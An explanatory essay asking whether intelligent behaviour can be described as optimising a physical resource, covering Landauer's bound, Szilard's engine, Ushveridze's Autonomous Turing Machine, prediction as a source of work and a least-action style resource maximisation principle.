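# Can intelligent behaviour be described as optimising a physical resource?

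## Energy, information and what it means to optimise a resource

A physical-resource account of intelligence explains intelligent behaviour as the optimisation of a physical quantity such as energy, free energy or entropy. The fullest statement is Ushveridze's *Can Turing machine be curious about its Turing test results?* (2016), three lectures that treat correctly predicted information as a fuel and the need to maintain a surplus as the source of a system's motivation. Critics object that such accounts leave out a creature's goals and how it represents its surroundings. Proponents of active inference, a theory from neuroscience, make the related claim that organisms act to keep their observations probable under a model of the world. In their view, organisms minimise variational free energy, which despite its name is a statistical quantity without units of energy.

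Northwestern crows open whelks, a kind of sea snail, by flying up and dropping them. In the field study *Selection and Dropping of Whelks By Northwestern Crows*, the birds took only the largest whelks on the shore and ignored smaller ones that were just as palatable. They judged size first by sight and then by weight, so a crow would sometimes pick up a whelk, lay it down and choose another. The crows also seem to drop whelks from close to the height that uses the least energy.

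One can describe a crow that drops whelks to break them as wanting to eat, having learned that big whelks are worth the effort, and looking for one. One can also describe it as a system that takes in more energy than it uses, and derive its choice of whelk and the height of its flight from that. The energy description has the advantage of making quantitative predictions. Anyone who knows the calories in a whelk, the energy needed to climb a metre and the chance that a shell breaks can calculate which whelks the crow should take and how high it should carry them, then check this against what crows do. But these calculations don't explain how the bird tells a heavy whelk from a light one, or what it is looking for before it has found one. Defenders of physical-resource accounts regard these as details to fill in later, while their critics think the details are most of what we mean by intelligence.

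### Work, entropy and free energy

Work is energy that a force transfers by moving something, and it is measured in joules. A crow that carries a ten-gram whelk five metres up does about half a joule of work on it. Heat is energy transferred to the random motion of molecules, and it is much harder to use. Air at a crow's body temperature would hold plenty of energy, but the crow could not use any of it to do work, because the second law of thermodynamics forbids a process whose only result is to turn heat from a source at one temperature into work.

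Entropy, the quantity behind that law, measures how uncertain the exact state of a system is. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) illustrates this with two coins, one that always lands heads and one that is fair. Tossing the first teaches an observer nothing, while tossing the second resolves one bit of uncertainty. The formula is S = −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible outcomes. For a physical system, the same sum, with natural logarithms and multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k (about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), gives the entropy in physical units. A particle that is equally likely to be in either of two wells has an entropy of k ln 2, and a particle that is certainly in the left one has none. Informational and thermodynamic entropy are the same for systems in thermal equilibrium, but not in general.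 For small systems weakly coupled to a large heat bath, informational entropy still governs the exchanges of energy. In terms of entropy, the second law is that the total entropy of a closed system never falls.

Thermodynamic free energy is the part of a system's energy that can become work when the surroundings stay at a fixed temperature. It is F = U − TS, where U is internal energy, T is temperature and S is entropy. At constant temperature, the most work a system can do equals the decrease in F. *Maximizing free energy gain* (2017) compares the work a system can yield to "cash on hand", as opposed to everything it nominally owns.

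Because S appears in the formula, thermodynamic free energy can change while the energy itself does not. The standard illustration is Leo Szilard's 1929 thought experiment, a one-molecule engine. A single molecule moves about in a box of volume V, in contact with a heat bath. Someone finds out which half holds the molecule and slides in a movable partition, attached to a weight so that the molecule raises the weight as it pushes the partition and expands to fill the whole box. The pressure of a one-molecule gas is kT divided by its volume, so integrating from V/2 to V gives kT ln 2 of work. The molecule's average energy stays the same because the temperature is constant. Its entropy rises by k ln 2 because it is no longer confined to a known half, so F falls by kT ln 2, exactly the work extracted.

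### What a bit costs

Szilard's engine appears to violate the second law by turning heat at a single temperature into work. It does not, because whoever runs the engine has recorded "left" or "right" and must use energy to clear that record before the next cycle. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum energy this takes.

The record can be modelled as a particle in one of two wells, ZERO and ONE, and the task is to get it into ZERO. If the operator knows where the particle is, this takes no net energy in principle. The operator can leave it alone if it is in ZERO, or push it over the barrier and brake it on the far side if it is in ONE. A reset, though, has to use the same procedure in both cases. No frictionless push can do that, because the same push run backwards would have to send a particle from ZERO to two different places, and under the laws of mechanics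 it can have only one future. So some energy must leave as heat. The entropy of the memory drops from k ln 2 to zero, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T this means at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. This minimum is the Landauer bound. It equals the work extracted by Szilard's engine, so over a full cycle the engine produces no net work at best.

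Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested the Landauer bound with a silica bead one micrometre in radius, suspended in water. A laser switching rapidly between two spots held the bead and created two wells, either of which it could occupy. The experimenters lowered the barrier between the wells, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead towards the well representing ZERO, and raised the barrier again. They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting. With slow cycles, the average heat released levelled off at the bound.

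The figure kT ln 2 assumes a memory with two symmetric states. If one state has more room than the other, erasure can take less work on average, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with an asymmetric trap that found this. For an account of behaviour, this exception matters less than how small the bound is. The half joule that lifts one whelk is enough to erase about 1.7 × 10²⁰ bits, or some twenty million terabytes, at kT ln 2 per bit. Ushveridze accepts that the energy in a bit is negligible on everyday scales and expects it to matter only for systems that work at the scale of molecules.

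A record can also be partly predictable, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence covers that case. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Toward the design principles of molecular machines* (2017) gives it as D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q). Suppose one memory cell holds a 0 95% of the time, while thermal motion has scrambled a second cell to fifty-fifty. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5), or about 0.49. It would be zero if the two cells had the same odds. Unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence depends on the order of the cells, and swapping them gives about 0.83.

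A system out of equilibrium has more thermodynamic free energy than the same system in equilibrium. *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of memory* (2017) gives the difference as kT times the divergence between the system's actual distribution and the equilibrium one. The lopsided cell therefore holds about 0.49 kT more than the same cell when scrambled, or roughly 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A cell that certainly holds a 0 has the full kT ln 2. Bérut and colleagues give a formula for the least heat released by a reset that works only part of the time, and at 95 per cent success it comes to the same 0.49 kT. The minimum heat released in preparing such a cell therefore equals the maximum work that can be extracted from it. Extracting that work requires a device set up for zeros rather than ones, so it depends on prediction.

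### Three claims about resources and behaviour

Writers who connect intelligence with energy tend to run together three claims of very different strength. They need separate names.

The *limit claim* is that a resource constrains behaviour. Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues start from this claim in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, and complain that many theories of intelligence ignore the finite energy, time and observations available to real machines. Their example is AIXI, a mathematical model of ideal decision-making that no computer can run. Hardly anyone disputes the limit claim, but it leaves open what the behaviour is for. A household budget, for example, limits what a family buys, but staying within it is rarely the family's main purpose.

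The *description claim* is that an observer can describe behaviour as if it optimised a resource. Biologists who model foraging do this by choosing a "currency", the quantity they assume the animal maximises, such as net energy gained per minute. They list the constraints, derive the best strategy and compare it with what the animal does. If the fit is poor, they conclude that they chose the wrong currency or missed a constraint. The method is informative only if they fix the currency in advance, since an observer who picks it afterwards can find one to suit almost any behaviour. Even then, they cannot infer motives from a good fit. For example, de Oliveira Junior and colleagues show that thermal equilibrium is the state of least free energy, so a cooling cup of coffee fits an optimisation description even though nobody thinks coffee has motives.

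The *motivation claim* is that motivation consists in optimising the resource. On this view, the crow's desire is its drive towards a positive energy balance, and on a beach that drive takes the form of an interest in whelks. Ushveridze makes this claim when he writes of the "natural motivation of any autonomous system" to keep the balance between accumulation and spending as high as possible. He also makes the description claim, that internally motivated behaviour could be "mathematically describable" as the optimal use of a resource, and he moves quickly between the two. Steunebrink and colleagues want machines to have an intrinsic motivation to use their resources better, but they propose to build that motivation in, and their machine still receives its goals from a user. Someone who rejects the motivation claim could still follow this design recommendation.

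None of these claims implies the next. Natural selection could have favoured crows that used energy efficiently because they left more young, even if the only drive in each bird was an appetite for large whelks. The description claim would then be true of crows, but the motivation claim would be false. A system could also be driven by its energy balance and manage it badly, in which case the motivation claim would be true and the description claim false. To distinguish an appetite for large whelks from a drive for energy, an experimenter would have to change the energy in a whelk without changing its size or taste, and see whether the crow's preference changed.

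### Goals and representations

Philosophers dispute the definitions of both terms, but working versions are enough to make the objectors' charge clear.

A *goal* is a state of affairs that a system tends to bring about or maintain, adjusting its behaviour when something gets in the way. The behaviour succeeds if it achieves or maintains that state. An open shell is a goal for the crow in this sense, since the bird will drop the same whelk repeatedly and seldom gives up before it breaks. Steunebrink and colleagues also distinguish goals from resources. On their account, a machine pursuing a goal fails if it exceeds its allowance of time or energy, but the allowance does not determine what it should pursue. The objection that physical-resource accounts leave out goals relies on the same distinction. Many different outcomes would leave a creature with the same energy balance, so the balance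 alone does not determine which outcome is its goal. A defender can answer that there is only one final goal, the surplus, and that open shells are a means to it. That answer depends on the motivation claim being true, because the description claim is too weak to support it.

A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something else, that the system uses in deciding what to do, and that can be wrong. The crow's estimate by eye of a whelk's size is a representation, since it guides which whelk the bird picks up and the weight in the bill can show it to be mistaken. Correlation alone does not make a state a representation. Information theorists measure correlation by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and de Oliveira Junior and colleagues point out that this measure is symmetric. The whelk therefore carries as much information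 about the crow's estimate as the estimate carries about the whelk, even though only the estimate is about something else. Even a weak correlation is not mistaken in the way an estimate can be. An account written wholly in joules and bits therefore leaves unexplained what makes an internal state accurate or inaccurate, and this is what the objectors mean when they call representation the missing part.

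## Information as fuel: the argument that prediction pays

A machine that predicts wrongly can lose energy, so even an account in terms of energy can give one kind of mistake a physical meaning. Ushveridze builds his case on this, starting from a version of Szilard's engine in which nobody checks where the molecule is. The builder commits the engine beforehand to one prediction of the molecule's position, and the engine keeps running only if that prediction is right often enough.

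### An engine set for one side

The memory cell is a cylinder in contact with a heat bath. A diaphragm divides it into equal halves, one of which contains a single atom. If the atom is on the left, a piston can slide in from the right as far as the diaphragm without resistance, because the right half is empty. When the diaphragm opens, the atom pushes the piston back out and does kT ln 2 of work, as in Szilard's engine. The amount of work does not depend on the cylinder's length, and Ushveridze takes this as a sign that it does not depend on how the bit is stored either. Afterwards the atom could be anywhere in the cylinder, and no more work can be extracted from the cell.

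The piston needs a flywheel to carry it through its turning points and on to the next cell. If every atom is on the left, the engine gains kT ln 2 per cell. A single atom on the right stops the engine, because the piston would have to compress that atom against the closed diaphragm to zero volume, which would take infinite work.

Ushveridze's remedy is to open the diaphragm early, when the piston has reached some point M between L/2 and L. He defines Q = L/2M, which is 0.5 if the piston never enters and 1 if it goes all the way to the diaphragm. If the atom is on the left, it expands from length M to L and yields work of kT ln(L/M), which equals kT ln(Q/0.5). If the atom is on the right, the piston first does work to compress it from L/2 to M − L/2, and only part of that work is recovered when the diaphragm opens. The net work obtained is kT ln((1 − Q)/0.5), which is a loss for any Q above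 0.5 but a finite one as long as Q stays below 1.

If R is the fraction of cells with the atom on the left, the average work per cell is

E = kT [R ln(Q/0.5) + (1 − R) ln((1 − Q)/0.5)].

The builder controls only Q. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives R/Q = (1 − R)/(1 − Q), so the best setting is Q = R. At Q = 0.9, for example, the piston turns back at 0.556L, where the left compartment is nine times as long as what remains of the right one. An atom free to move between the two would spend nine tenths of its time on the left. If nine in ten atoms on the tape are already on the left, opening the diaphragm doesn't change the odds and wastes no work. On any other tape, opening the diaphragm shifts the odds, and the engine fails to extract the work that this shift could have done.

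The table gives the average work per cell, in units of kT, for five settings on two tapes.

| Setting Q | Turning point M | Tape with R = 0.9 | Random tape (R = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00L | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.71L | +0.25 | −0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.56L | +0.37 | −0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.505L | +0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.5005L | 0.00 | −2.76 |

The matched engine gains 0.37 kT per cell. The same engine loses 0.51 kT per cell on a random tape and breaks even when about 73 per cent of the atoms are on the left. Overestimating the tape's regularity also reduces the gain. An engine set for 99.9 per cent of atoms on the left gains almost nothing when the true figure is 90 per cent.

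Ushveridze also allows for cells whose diaphragm is off centre. If P is the left compartment's share of the cylinder, P replaces 0.5 in the first logarithm and 1 − P replaces it in the second. The formula then splits into two Kullback-Leibler divergences:

E = kT [D(R‖P) − D(R‖Q)].

D(R‖P) measures how far the atoms are from the distribution that heat alone would give them, and it determines the maximum extractable work. D(R‖Q) measures how badly the engine's setting fits the tape, and it is subtracted from that maximum. When P equals R, the atoms are already in equilibrium, and the most net work an engine can extract is zero.

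Exchanging P and Q reverses the sign of E, so Ushveridze pictures the engine and its environment as competing for the same energy, each adjusting the quantity it controls. This works mathematically, but the environment here is a row of cylinders, which does not move its diaphragms in order to deprive the engine of energy.

### Why learning pays

An engine could avoid prediction by measuring each cell before choosing which side to enter from. As with Szilard's engine, this yields no net work over a full cycle, because erasing the records takes at least as much work as the engine extracts. The engine can gain net work only if it can choose correctly without measuring every cell, by relying on a regularity in the tape. This is the core of Ushveridze's argument that prediction yields net work.

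Many regularities don't show up in the overall frequencies. If a tape has long runs of 0s and long runs of 1s, in equal amounts, an engine with one fixed setting can extract no work from it. Ushveridze first imagines two engines, one for runs of 0s and one for runs of 1s, and a device that occasionally checks a cell to decide which engine should run. Each check uses kT ln 2 of work, but rarer checks leave the wrong engine running for longer after a run ends. For runs with an average length of N cells, he finds that the best interval between checks is √(2N) cells. With N = 200, this means a check every 20 cells and a loss of about 10 per cent of the available work. With N = 20,000, the loss is about 1 per cent. The estimate is optimistic, because it assumes a loss of only kT ln 2 for each cell the wrong engine processes, and an engine set close to certainty would lose far more.

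Comparing each symbol with the previous one works better. This comparison, called exclusive-or, gives 0 when the two match and 1 when they differ. When runs average 200 cells, it gives a 1 about once every 200 cells. A single engine set for that rate recovers about 95.5 per cent of kT ln 2 per cell.

The comparison itself can be done with arbitrarily little energy. The Landauer bound applies when a computation destroys information. This one destroys none if the machine keeps the current symbol alongside the result, since together they determine the previous symbol. Computations whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs are called reversible. Ushveridze builds them from the Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits if a third bit is 1 and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Such gates can perform any computation, and since they only rearrange bits, they never change the number of 0s and 1s. Computing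 therefore yields no energy either. Instead, it puts data into a form that a given engine can run on, which Ushveridze compares to cooking food before eating it.

Rearranging the symbols cannot add anything to the tape, though. Any string can be sorted by swapping symbols until all the 0s are at one end and all the 1s at the other, but the right sequence of swaps depends on the string. For random tapes, the machine would need a new sequence each time, and storing it would take as much memory as the sorting freed. Ushveridze therefore defines learning as finding one procedure that sorts a stream of similar strings fairly well, which he calls statistical sorting. This only works if the strings have something in common.

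Ushveridze's treatment of memory implies that a machine can benefit from a regularity without forecasting. A machine that holds the last few symbols on a tape can predict the incoming symbol from the older ones, or it can work out the oldest stored symbol from the newer ones just before discarding it. Ushveridze calls the latter explanation and shows that it is always reversible, while prediction sometimes loses information and so requires energy. On a tape whose statistics stay the same, the past is exactly as predictable from the future as the future is from the past. The way to exploit a pattern that uses the least energy may therefore be to wait and account for each symbol afterwards.

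### The Autonomous Turing Machine

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that moves along a tape, reading and rewriting symbols according to fixed rules. It can carry out any computation, but its users supply the program and the data, and its definition doesn't include an energy source. Ushveridze's Autonomous Turing Machine has no users and no power supply. It runs on the work it extracts from the data it reads, which is stored in an endless line or grid of one-bit cells.

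1. The machine reads the symbol in its current cell.
2. Reversible gates combine this symbol with earlier ones that the machine holds in a short-term memory. If the gates suit the pattern in the data, the result is nearly always 0, and a 1 marks an error.
3. The result passes to an engine set for 0s, which extracts work from it and leaves it random.
4. The work goes into a reservoir. Ushveridze measures its contents in bits, because a stock of energy can equally be a stock of known 0s.
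5. While the results stay at 0, the machine moves from cell to cell by a stored routine. This costs nothing in principle, since it creates no new information. An error triggers a copying gate, which writes the details of a new move into the register that controls the machine's motion.
6. After the move, the machine resets that register to 0. This is an erasure, so it draws energy from the reservoir.

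If the reservoir empties, the machine stops, which Ushveridze calls its death. He writes the energy balance as E = U − A, in units of kT ln 2, where U is the number of cells the gates turned into a 0, and A is the number of 1s the machine wrote into its control register in response to errors and later cleared. For example, if there are 100 cells and ten errors, and each error leads to a move that takes two 1s to specify, the balance is 90 − 20, a surplus of 70.

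This sum is too favourable because it counts a full bit for every correct cell and ignores the effect of errors on the engine. Under Ushveridze's work formula, an engine matched to nine 0s in ten extracts 0.37 kT per cell, or 53 units from 100 cells, so the surplus is 33. If each move took six 1s to specify, the simple sum would still show a surplus of 30, but the machine would be losing energy. The sum also assumes that everything happens infinitely slowly. Ushveridze grants that faster motion must use more energy and says he does not yet have a realistic way to model this.

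On a one-dimensional tape, the machine gains nothing by turning back because it has already scrambled the cells behind it, so it can only keep moving forward and improve its gates. On a grid, or if it can jump, it can also choose which data it encounters.

Ushveridze illustrates this with a black-and-white image that contains a horizontal line. The machine begins by moving at random between neighbouring pixels, and each random choice uses energy. Over time, it records that a step right from a black pixel leads to another black pixel more often than expected by chance. It stores "black, right, black" as a pattern, and from then on it moves right from a black pixel instead of choosing at random. The machine is now better at predicting what it will read and uses less energy to decide where to go.

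### Curiosity and the zero-signal principle

Ushveridze complains that existing learning systems can learn but have no need to. The Autonomous Turing Machine is meant to have that need. It runs down unless it takes in more energy than it uses, and its intake depends on how well its gates fit the data. Any pattern it has not yet found is fuel it cannot use. Using fuel also destroys it, so the machine has to keep moving to new cells, where the old patterns may not hold. It therefore has to keep looking for regularities to survive, and Ushveridze identifies this need with curiosity.

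Ushveridze generalises the idea in what he calls the zero-signal principle. Any autonomous intelligent system that can partly control its incoming data should be motivated to bring those data as close as possible to zero. "Zero" is whatever signal keeps the system's engine running best, so the engine also determines what is good for the system. The system's actions on the outside world select which data arrive, and its internal actions (computation) rearrange the data afterwards. He presents this as one form of his resource maximisation principle, the claim that an autonomous system follows the path with the largest total of consumption minus spending.

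Several familiar abilities can then be explained in terms of energy. Memory is useful because combining an old pattern with a similar new one gives a string of zeros. Forming concepts is useful because a group of similar items is a uniform stretch of data. For the machine on its tape, these explanations follow from the work formula. Ushveridze also explains habits, music, poetry and the search for symmetries in physics this way, but has to include emotional, financial and mental resources as well as energy. The formula doesn't provide a way to measure those other resources, so the wider explanations are analogies.

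Needing to learn also doesn't by itself make a machine curious. The formula shows that a machine that searches for patterns will outlast one that doesn't, provided that the patterns exist and the search uses little enough energy. But the six steps above don't include a search for better gates. Ushveridze adds a separate learning procedure for that, which starts with random moves and looks for combinations that occur more often than they would by chance.

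Searching also uses energy, which the machine has to recover afterwards. Suppose that finding the right setting for a tape of nine 0s in ten leaves the machine with 100 used one-bit records to clear. Clearing them at kT ln 2 each takes about 69 kT. The machine gains 0.37 kT per cell, so it needs about 190 more cells of the same kind to recover that energy. If the pattern changes sooner, the search uses more energy than it yields. A machine on a long stretch of 0s already gets the maximum yield from every cell, so it gains nothing by learning until the stretch ends. The argument therefore supports curiosity in surroundings where patterns last long enough for the machine to recover the energy used in searching, but change often enough that it needs to keep learning.

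### What the engine uses up

Ushveridze presents the formula E = kTI ln 2, where I is the number of bits, as an equivalence between information and energy, and compares it to Einstein's E = mc². The comparison is misleading because the work comes from the heat bath, as in Szilard's engine, and the engine uses up the cell's thermodynamic free energy. The factor T reflects this, since a bit yields twice as much work at 600 kelvin as at 300 kelvin, whereas the energy in a gram of matter does not depend on the temperature of its surroundings.

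The word "information" is also awkward here, because the best fuel is a tape that gives no new information when read. If every cell holds a 0, the engine can extract the full kT ln 2 of work per cell, whereas it can extract none from a tape whose contents are unpredictable. Ushveridze recognises this, insisting that information must be known in advance to serve as fuel. His argument still holds if "information" means "order that the engine is built to exploit".

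*Work and information processing in a solvable model of Maxwell's demon* (Mandal and Jarzynski, 2012) gives a fully worked-out model of such an engine. The device has three states, A, B and C, and heat makes it jump between them at random. A frictionless flywheel moves a tape of bits past the device without adding energy. The device can jump from C to A only if the bit beside it flips from 0 to 1 at the same moment, and from A to C only if the bit flips from 1 to 0. Each jump from C to A also lifts a small weight, using heat from the surroundings.

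If all the incoming bits are 0, the device can never complete a net backward turn, because that would require an incoming 1. It can complete a forward turn, which changes the bit to a 1. Random jumps therefore add up to steady rotation, and the outgoing tape records the turns. Mandal and Jarzynski prove that the average work per bit cannot exceed kT times the increase in the tape's entropy per bit. They conclude that a blank or partly blank memory is a resource the engine consumes. With a heavier weight, the same device runs in reverse, and the falling weight clears the tape.

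Their equations also show how far a specific mechanism can fall short of the ideal. On a tape with nine 0s in ten, the three-state device delivers about 0.17 kT per bit, even with the best choice of weight and unlimited time at each bit. Ushveridze's matched engine gets 0.37 kT from the same tape. Its piston moves slowly against a changing force, while the three-state device lifts a fixed weight. The device approaches perfect efficiency only when the weight almost balances the pull of the tape, and then it hardly turns. In *An autonomous and reversible Maxwell's demon* (2013), a modified version becomes reversible when the tape can move in both directions.

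The device has no model of the tape in any ordinary sense, and it does not learn. Mandal and Jarzynski point out that one can equally say the bits drive the engine because they tend to become random, and the device merely makes this easier. They also sketch a version that takes in matched pairs, such as 00 and 11, and lifts a weight even when 0s and 1s are equally common. *Sequence complexity and work extraction* (2015) studies tapes with correlated bits more generally, and finds that changes in how well earlier bits predict later ones also limit the work. Both results support the claim that patterns can serve as fuel, but in both the pattern has to match a mechanism that someone has already built.

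Experimenters have tested the exchange between information and work in both directions. Bérut and colleagues measured the heat released in erasing a bit in their bead experiment. In the other direction, Mandal and Jarzynski cite a 2010 experiment in which Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues reported converting information into energy. These experiments tested single steps and do not show whether a machine could support itself by its predictions. Mandal and Jarzynski also say that the standard explanation, in which the heat released by erasure preserves the second law, is widely accepted, though some critics doubt that a string of random data has any thermodynamic significance.

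### Memory that does not predict

The engines described so far draw work from a tape. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) studies the opposite arrangement, in which a changing signal does work on a system and some of that work is lost. The system might be a molecule in a cell whose surroundings fluctuate. At each step, a change in the signal changes the energy of the system's current state, and the system then relaxes towards equilibrium with the new signal.

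Because the system responds to the signal, its state carries information about it. Still and colleagues call the mutual information between the system's state and the current signal its memory, and the mutual information between that state and the next signal its predictive power. They prove that the average work lost as the signal changes is

W = kT (memory − predictive power),

with both quantities in natural units, in which one bit is ln 2. They call the difference "nostalgia".

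For example, a signal might have two equally common values, and a system's state might always match the current one. The system's memory is then ln 2, or 0.69. If the signal changes at random, the system's state has no predictive power, and each step wastes 0.69 kT. If the signal stays the same nine times in ten, the predictive power is 0.37 and the waste falls to 0.33 kT. If the signal alternates, the current value determines the next one and nothing is wasted at this stage. The matched engine's yield on a tape of nine 0s in ten has the same figure, 0.37, because in both cases it measures how far the odds are from even.

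The total work wasted over many steps is at least the sum of the nostalgia at each step, because the system can lose further work while it relaxes. Still and colleagues use this result to tighten the Landauer bound. A device that erases information while a signal drives it must release heat for its nostalgia as well as for the bits it erases, so it can reach the Landauer bound only if its memory is fully predictive. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) notes that the derivation makes one assumption, that the system's free energy falls as it relaxes.

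This result is stricter than Ushveridze's and holds arbitrarily far from equilibrium, but it is conditional. Still and colleagues claim only that a system must be predictive if it has to keep a memory and run as efficiently as possible. A system with no memory, such as a pebble unaffected by the signal, has no nostalgia and so satisfies the equation perfectly. The equation doesn't explain why a system should keep a memory in the first place.

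They also assume that the system has no effect on the signal. The Autonomous Turing Machine breaks this assumption when it chooses which cell to read next, which is the part of its behaviour most like curiosity. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, similarly limits the scope of the result. He accepts it as a reason not to count useless memory towards intelligence, but argues that it does not by itself lead to intelligent control, for which he uses other theories.

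Still and colleagues expect the result to matter for living things because efficiency helps organisms compete, though they add that robustness and sensitivity matter too. Some molecular machines come close to perfect efficiency. The rotary enzyme F₁-ATPase, for example, can turn against nearly the largest opposing force that its fuel allows. That fuel is ATP, which releases about 20 kT per molecule when it breaks down. An engine gaining 0.37 kT per cell would have to read about 54 cells to match one ATP molecule. Even at the molecular scale, where Ushveridze expects information to matter as fuel, chemical fuel yields much more energy.

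### Maximum work and maximum likelihood

Learning algorithms often choose the model that gives the observed data the highest probability, a method called maximum likelihood. Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2020) show in *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production* that, for a certain class of engines, this is the same as choosing the engine that extracts the most work.

Ushveridze's engine is a simple case. Treat its setting Q as a model in which each cell independently holds a 0 with probability Q. The total work from a tape of n cells is then

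W = kT (ln L + n ln 2),

where L now stands for the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the whole tape. For a tape with ninety 0s and ten 1s, the setting Q = 0.9 gives a log-likelihood of −32.5. Adding 100 ln 2, or 69.3, leaves 36.8 kT of work. The setting Q = 0.5 gives a log-likelihood of −69.3 and therefore no work. Since n ln 2 is the same for every setting, ranking the settings by work and ranking them by likelihood gives the same order.

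Boyd and colleagues extend this to engines with memory and to data with patterns in time. For example, an engine without memory extracts no work from a source that alternates between 0 and 1, because each symbol seems random on its own, but an engine with memory can read the first symbol and predict the rest. They consider many candidate engines, each built around its own model of the source, and give them all the same training data. The model determines how the engine's energy levels change as it processes a symbol, so a wrong model wastes work. They find that the work extracted rises linearly with the model's log-likelihood, so the candidate that lifts its weight highest has the maximum-likelihood model.

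This result gives the strongest support here for Ushveridze's claim that learning and gathering energy can be the same problem. It holds only for engines that would waste nothing if their own model were correct. Real devices also lose energy through friction and by running too fast, so a well-built device with a poor model could gather more energy than a badly built one with a good model. Boyd and colleagues also mention earlier work in which an ordinary machine-learning method did markedly better than physical systems that adapt spontaneously to their surroundings.

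In their scheme, someone or something outside the engines compares the weights and keeps the winner, while each engine runs as it was built. This supports the description claim, since an observer can describe the selected engine as optimising work. The motivation claim would need an engine that changes its own model because its energy is running low, which their proof does not require.

Boyd and colleagues also leave open how well a selected engine performs on new data. The one-atom engine shows why this matters. Suppose the training data are the first five cells of a tape on which nine cells in ten hold a 0. There is a 59 per cent chance that all five hold 0s. If they do, the setting that extracts the most work from them is Q = 1, which is also the maximum-likelihood model. The next 1 arrives about ten cells later on average, and there the piston meets infinite resistance and the engine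 stops.

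## From an energy balance to a law of behaviour

The work formula gives the yield of a single cell. A machine that can choose where to go next also needs a way to compare whole routes, and Ushveridze compares them by a single total. In state x, a system takes in a resource at the rate U(x). It spends the resource at a rate A, which depends on how fast its state changes (x′), on the acceleration (x″) and possibly on further derivatives. Over a path from time t₀ to time t₁, the total is

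J = ∫ [U(x) − A(x′, x″, …)] dt.

The resource maximisation principle is the claim that an autonomous system follows the path with the largest J. Ushveridze presents it as an extension of the least action principle to open systems, which exchange energy with their surroundings. Physicists use the least action principle to derive the motion of balls and pendulums.

### A robot in search of fuel

To reach such a law, Ushveridze ignores the internal parts of the Autonomous Turing Machine and treats it as a point-like robot crossing fuel-bearing ground. V(x) is the richness of the ground at position x. The robot collects fuel at the rate eV(x), where e measures how well it extracts the fuel. Ushveridze assumes that the effort of moving grows with both distance and speed. The simplest formula with that property gives a cost of mv²/2 per unit of time, where v is speed and m measures how hard the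 robot is to move. The total is then

J = ∫ [eV(x) − mv²/2] dt.

Physicists define the action of a moving particle as the integral of its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. Between two given points, in a given time, the particle takes a path that makes the action stationary, which means that slight changes to the path leave the action the same to a first approximation. With the sign reversed, the robot's total is the action of a particle with mass m and potential energy eV(x). Both problems therefore lead to the same equation,

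m x″ = −e V′(x),

where V′ is the slope of the richness.

When the ground gets steadily richer in fuel to the right, the robot moves like a ball thrown straight up. It sets off to the right quickly, slows as it reaches richer ground, and then turns back. It therefore crosses poor ground quickly and spends more time where fuel is plentiful. Ushveridze advises businesses to do the same, slowing down near a deposit of resources and crossing a desert quickly.

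The match with mechanics depends on the formula for the energy used in moving, which Ushveridze chose for its simplicity. A vehicle moving against air resistance needs power that grows roughly as the cube of its speed, so its best route would obey a different equation. The link to thermodynamics is weaker still. Ushveridze assumes that e and m are both proportional to temperature, because frozen soil is harder to drill and wet soil is harder to walk on. Temperature then comes out of the integral as a common factor, leaving a quantity with the units of entropy. The factor of temperature is only an assumption for a robot on soil, whereas it follows from the physics of a gas in the one-atom engine.

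### Six units of time

If the robot moves in short steps of length Δt, the equation becomes what Ushveridze calls a "next step rule":

next position = 2 × current position − previous position − (Δt)² (e/m) V′.

The robot only needs to know where it is, where it was one step ago and how the richness changes nearby. Suppose V = x, e and m are both 1, and the robot starts at zero and travels for six units of time. With time steps of one unit, the robot finds its next position by doubling its current position, then subtracting its previous position and 1. The table shows four robots that use this rule and differ only in their first step. The totals are for smooth motion through the listed positions.

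| First step | Positions after 1 to 6 units | Total J | Fuel needed at the start | Consumption plus spending, per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5, −2, −4.5, −8, −12.5, −18 | −72 | 72 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5, 4, 4.5, 4, 2.5, 0 | 9 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 5.5 | 5.5, 10, 13.5, 16, 17.5, 18 | 36 | 14.9 | 18 |
| 8.5 | 8.5, 16, 22.5, 28, 32.5, 36 | 9 | 50.3 | 40.5 |

A robot that has to return to its start must take a first step of 2.5. It collects 18 units of fuel and uses 9, for a net gain of 9. A robot that may end anywhere does best with a first step of 5.5, which takes it to position 18. It collects 72 units and uses 36, for a net gain of 36. The best net gain for a robot that has to finish at position b is 9 + 3b − b²/12, which is largest at b = 18 and becomes a loss when b is below about −2.8. The requirement to return home is therefore an input to the calculation and does not follow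 from maximising the net gain of fuel.

When the end of the path is free, the best path brings the robot to rest as time runs out, since any movement in the last moment would use fuel with no time left to collect more. The robot has to work out this path before it sets off. *Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) describes the same trade-off for learning hardware, where leaving both ends of a path open removes the need to specify them, but the computation must then go over the whole path repeatedly and cannot just run forwards in time.

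Ushveridze recognises that the rule leaves the first step undefined, because there is no previous position at the start, and that the robot can find this step only by looking at the problem as a whole. In the first row of the table, a robot that starts from rest and then follows the rule slides to −18 and loses 72 units, whereas one that ignored the rule and stayed at zero would have lost nothing.

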